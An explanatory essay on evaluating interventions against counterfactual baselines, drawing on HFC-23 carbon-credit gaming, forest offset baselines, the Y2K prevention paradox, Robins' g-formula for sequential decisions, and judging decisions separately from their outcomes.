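A forest developer can exaggerate the threat to its forest, but a factory operator can change the actual quantity that the credits are supposed to reduce.

Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, and a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Destroying the gas cost little, and plants in developing countries earned credits for doing so under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme. *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, put the profit from the credits at up to five times the profit from the refrigerant.

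Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and lets its HFC-23 waste rise from 2% of that to 3%. It then has another 100 tonnes to destroy, which earns it 1.17 million credits. The air is no cleaner, because the plant made the extra gas only to destroy it, but the buyers of the credits may now emit 1.17 million tonnes more carbon dioxide.

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, compared the same plants at different times and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could claim no credits. Because each plant is compared with itself, differences between plants can't explain the result. A manager who expected credits to resume could have put off production until they did, which would exaggerate the contrast, but that delay would still be a response to the credits. The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010, according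 to Carbon Market Watch (2011).

Russian plants earned credits under a parallel scheme, Joint Implementation, which had weaker international oversight. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) examined plants that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 three projects removed safeguards from their documents and raised production of the gases to unprecedented levels. After that, Russian plants received an estimated 28 to 33 million excess credits, each representing a tonne of carbon dioxide.

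Paying for HFC-23 destruction did not necessarily raise total emissions everywhere. The Clean Development Mechanism also withheld credits for some gas that plants kept out of the air, and that shortfall may have nearly offset the excess credits it issued. But an evaluator who assumed the payments didn't affect each plant's waste would have missed both the excess and its cause.

### Rules for forest baselines now

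According to the Third World Network, Verra published a new forest method in November 2023 under which it manages baseline setting itself. Swinfield and colleagues write that under the new rules, Verra's VM0048 and a rival standard, ART TREES, both start from average deforestation over the previous five or six years across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province. Data providers with no stake in the number of credits do the analysis. Developers can therefore no longer pick their own reference areas, which in the old projects were easier to reach and less forested than the land they represented.

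But the new baselines are still forecasts. In jurisdictions without a project, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. These errors would roughly cancel out if jurisdictions joined at random, but governments that expect deforestation to fall anyway have the most to gain from joining. The prospect of credits could also encourage clearing just before the baseline is fixed, much as credits encouraged the chemical plants to produce more waste.

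Swinfield and colleagues would issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forest over the same years. Some methods for tree planting and forest management already work this way. The comparison wouldn't delay payment, because developers already have to wait for measurements of their own forest, but it would make their income harder to predict. West and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately degrade the comparison forest, so whoever runs such a scheme would do well to keep the comparison areas secret or choose them late.

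### When nothing happens

When prevention works, the evaluator sees little happen. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits and could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the problem had been a false alarm.

The quiet New Year was weak evidence for that. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it was imaginary, a quiet New Year was certain, and if it was real, the repairs gave a 90% chance of one. Afterwards the probability that the danger was real is

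(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

which is hardly any change. The better the repairs, the less the outcome can reveal about whether anyone needed them. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm, and so isn't a self-consistent forecast, meets the same suspicion.

Better evidence comes from systems tested before their repair and from systems that nobody repaired. If a computer failed when engineers set its clock forward to 2000, the fault in that machine was real. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy and Russia, which had prepared less than the United States and also had few serious failures. The comparison is fair to ask for, but spillover weakens it because those countries used software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. They also relied less on computers.

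Without the repair programme, companies would still have fixed their machines as they failed, so the baseline should include those repairs. Fixing on failure might have been cheaper for a payroll program, but for a power station the wait could have been intolerable. So the danger may have been real and some of the spending still wasteful.

The case for protecting the ozone layer is easier to make. Before governments agreed to phase out certain refrigerants and sprays, chemists had shown how chlorine from them destroys ozone, and instruments had recorded a large seasonal loss over Antarctica. Chlorine levels in the atmosphere then began to fall. People could observe each of these steps, although nobody could observe what would have happened if production had continued. Similarly, a town that replaces a water main before it bursts can dig up the old pipe and measure how much metal was left.

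### When an early act guides later ones

So far each intervention has been a single event. Often, though, someone acts, sees what happens and then acts again. The usual practice of comparing similar cases can then hide the effect of the first action.

Suppose some towns replace worn valves in year 1 and others don't. In year 2, inspectors record whether each network is leaking badly. They find bad leaks in 60% of networks without new valves and 20% of those with them. Success means reliable service in year 5. Half of the badly leaking networks succeed, as do 90% of the others, whether or not they got new valves. The example assumes that the two groups of towns were alike at the start and ignores any later help.

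| | Leaking badly in year 2 | Not leaking badly | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New valves | 20% of towns, 50% succeed | 80% of towns, 90% succeed | 82% |
| No new valves | 60% of towns, 50% succeed | 40% of towns, 90% succeed | 66% |

The valves raise success by 16 points. But an analyst who compares towns in the same condition finds that success is 50% with or without valves in one condition and 90% with or without them in the other, so she reports that the valves do nothing. Her arithmetic is right, but she has held fixed what the valves were meant to change. Sorting water systems by their condition after the engineers' visit is the same mistake.

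Ignoring the leaks fails as a remedy once they influence what towns do next. Suppose that towns with bad leaks call in outside engineers, who raise their chance of success from 50% to 70%, and that the other towns manage alone. Towns with engineers then succeed less often than towns without them, 70% against 90%, because the engineers again go to the worst cases. The analyst therefore has to compare towns with the same leaks when she judges the engineers, but must not do so when she judges the valves.

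The epidemiologist James Robins published a solution in 1986. He was studying the health of factory workers, where people who fall ill tend to leave and so stop being exposed to whatever made them ill. His *g-formula* for two periods, with a₁ for the first act, l for the condition that follows it and a₂ for the second act, is

P(success if a₁, then a₂) = sum over l of P(l given a₁) × P(success given a₁, l and a₂)

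The second factor compares cases in the same condition, which deals with the engineers. The first lets the condition vary as the early act makes it vary, which preserves the effect of the valves. If no town calls engineers, the formula gives the figures in the table:

with new valves: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%

without: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66%

The second act can also be a rule that depends on the condition. If every town with bad leaks calls engineers, then

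with new valves: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 90% = 86%

without: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 90% = 78%

The valves now add 8 points instead of 16, because the engineers would have rescued some of the networks that the valves protected. The valves have no single effect to report until someone specifies what the towns would do later.

The formula needs data that may not exist. If every leaking network had called engineers, nobody would know that half would have succeeded without them. The formula also assumes, like the earlier comparison of troubled water systems, that the analyst has recorded everything that influenced both the acts and the results.

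The forest studies may have this problem to a small degree. Swinfield and colleagues matched forests partly on travel times from 2019, when most of the projects had already begun. As they acknowledge, the projects may have affected transport by then. If a project kept a road out of a forest, matching it with other roadless forests would hide part of what the project achieved.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

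Even a perfect estimate of what the waterworks achieved wouldn't settle whether the council was right to build it. Suppose the council had borrowed the full cost in advance and had good reason to put its chance of finishing at 90%. Against a steady service of 100, its expected gain was

0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 320 = +40

Then the contractor goes bankrupt, and the town ends up 320 worse off. A neighbouring council faces the same possible gain and loss but has only a 60% chance of finishing, so its expected result is −80. It gets lucky and gains 80. Voters who look only at the results will vote out the first council and re-elect the second.

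Voters who know nothing else about a council can learn something from its results. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be the careful kind that finishes 90% of its projects or the careless kind that finishes 60%. They should think it 80% likely to be careless after one failure (0.4 against 0.1), and 60% likely to be careful after one success (0.9 against 0.6). But if they can read the forecasts and evidence that the council had before it voted, they can judge its reasoning directly, so one result adds little information.

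The council's decision should be judged on what it could easily have found out, as well as what it knew. If bankruptcy was the only thing likely to stop the work, a reliable check on the contractor's finances before signing would have been worth up to 32, since it would have avoided a one in ten chance of losing 320. A council that skipped a check costing 1 made a bad decision even if the contractor turned out to be solvent.

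We can learn more about decisions from a series of results than from any single one. Of the 18 forest projects whose credits West and his colleagues examined, 16 had forecast far more deforestation than their comparison sites suggested, one had forecast about the same and one had forecast less. If honest errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, at least 16 of the 17 forecasts that differed would be too high only about once in 7,300 times. The errors weren't independent, because projects in the same country faced the same markets and several used the same method, so the pattern is less unlikely than that. A shared method with a built-in bias could also produce it without any dishonesty. But Swinfield and colleagues note that developers could choose among several approved methods and tended to choose ones that gave higher figures, and that for most projects another approved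 method, or different settings, could have given a more believable estimate. Those developers made their choice when they wrote their forecasts, so what later happened to the forest doesn't excuse it.
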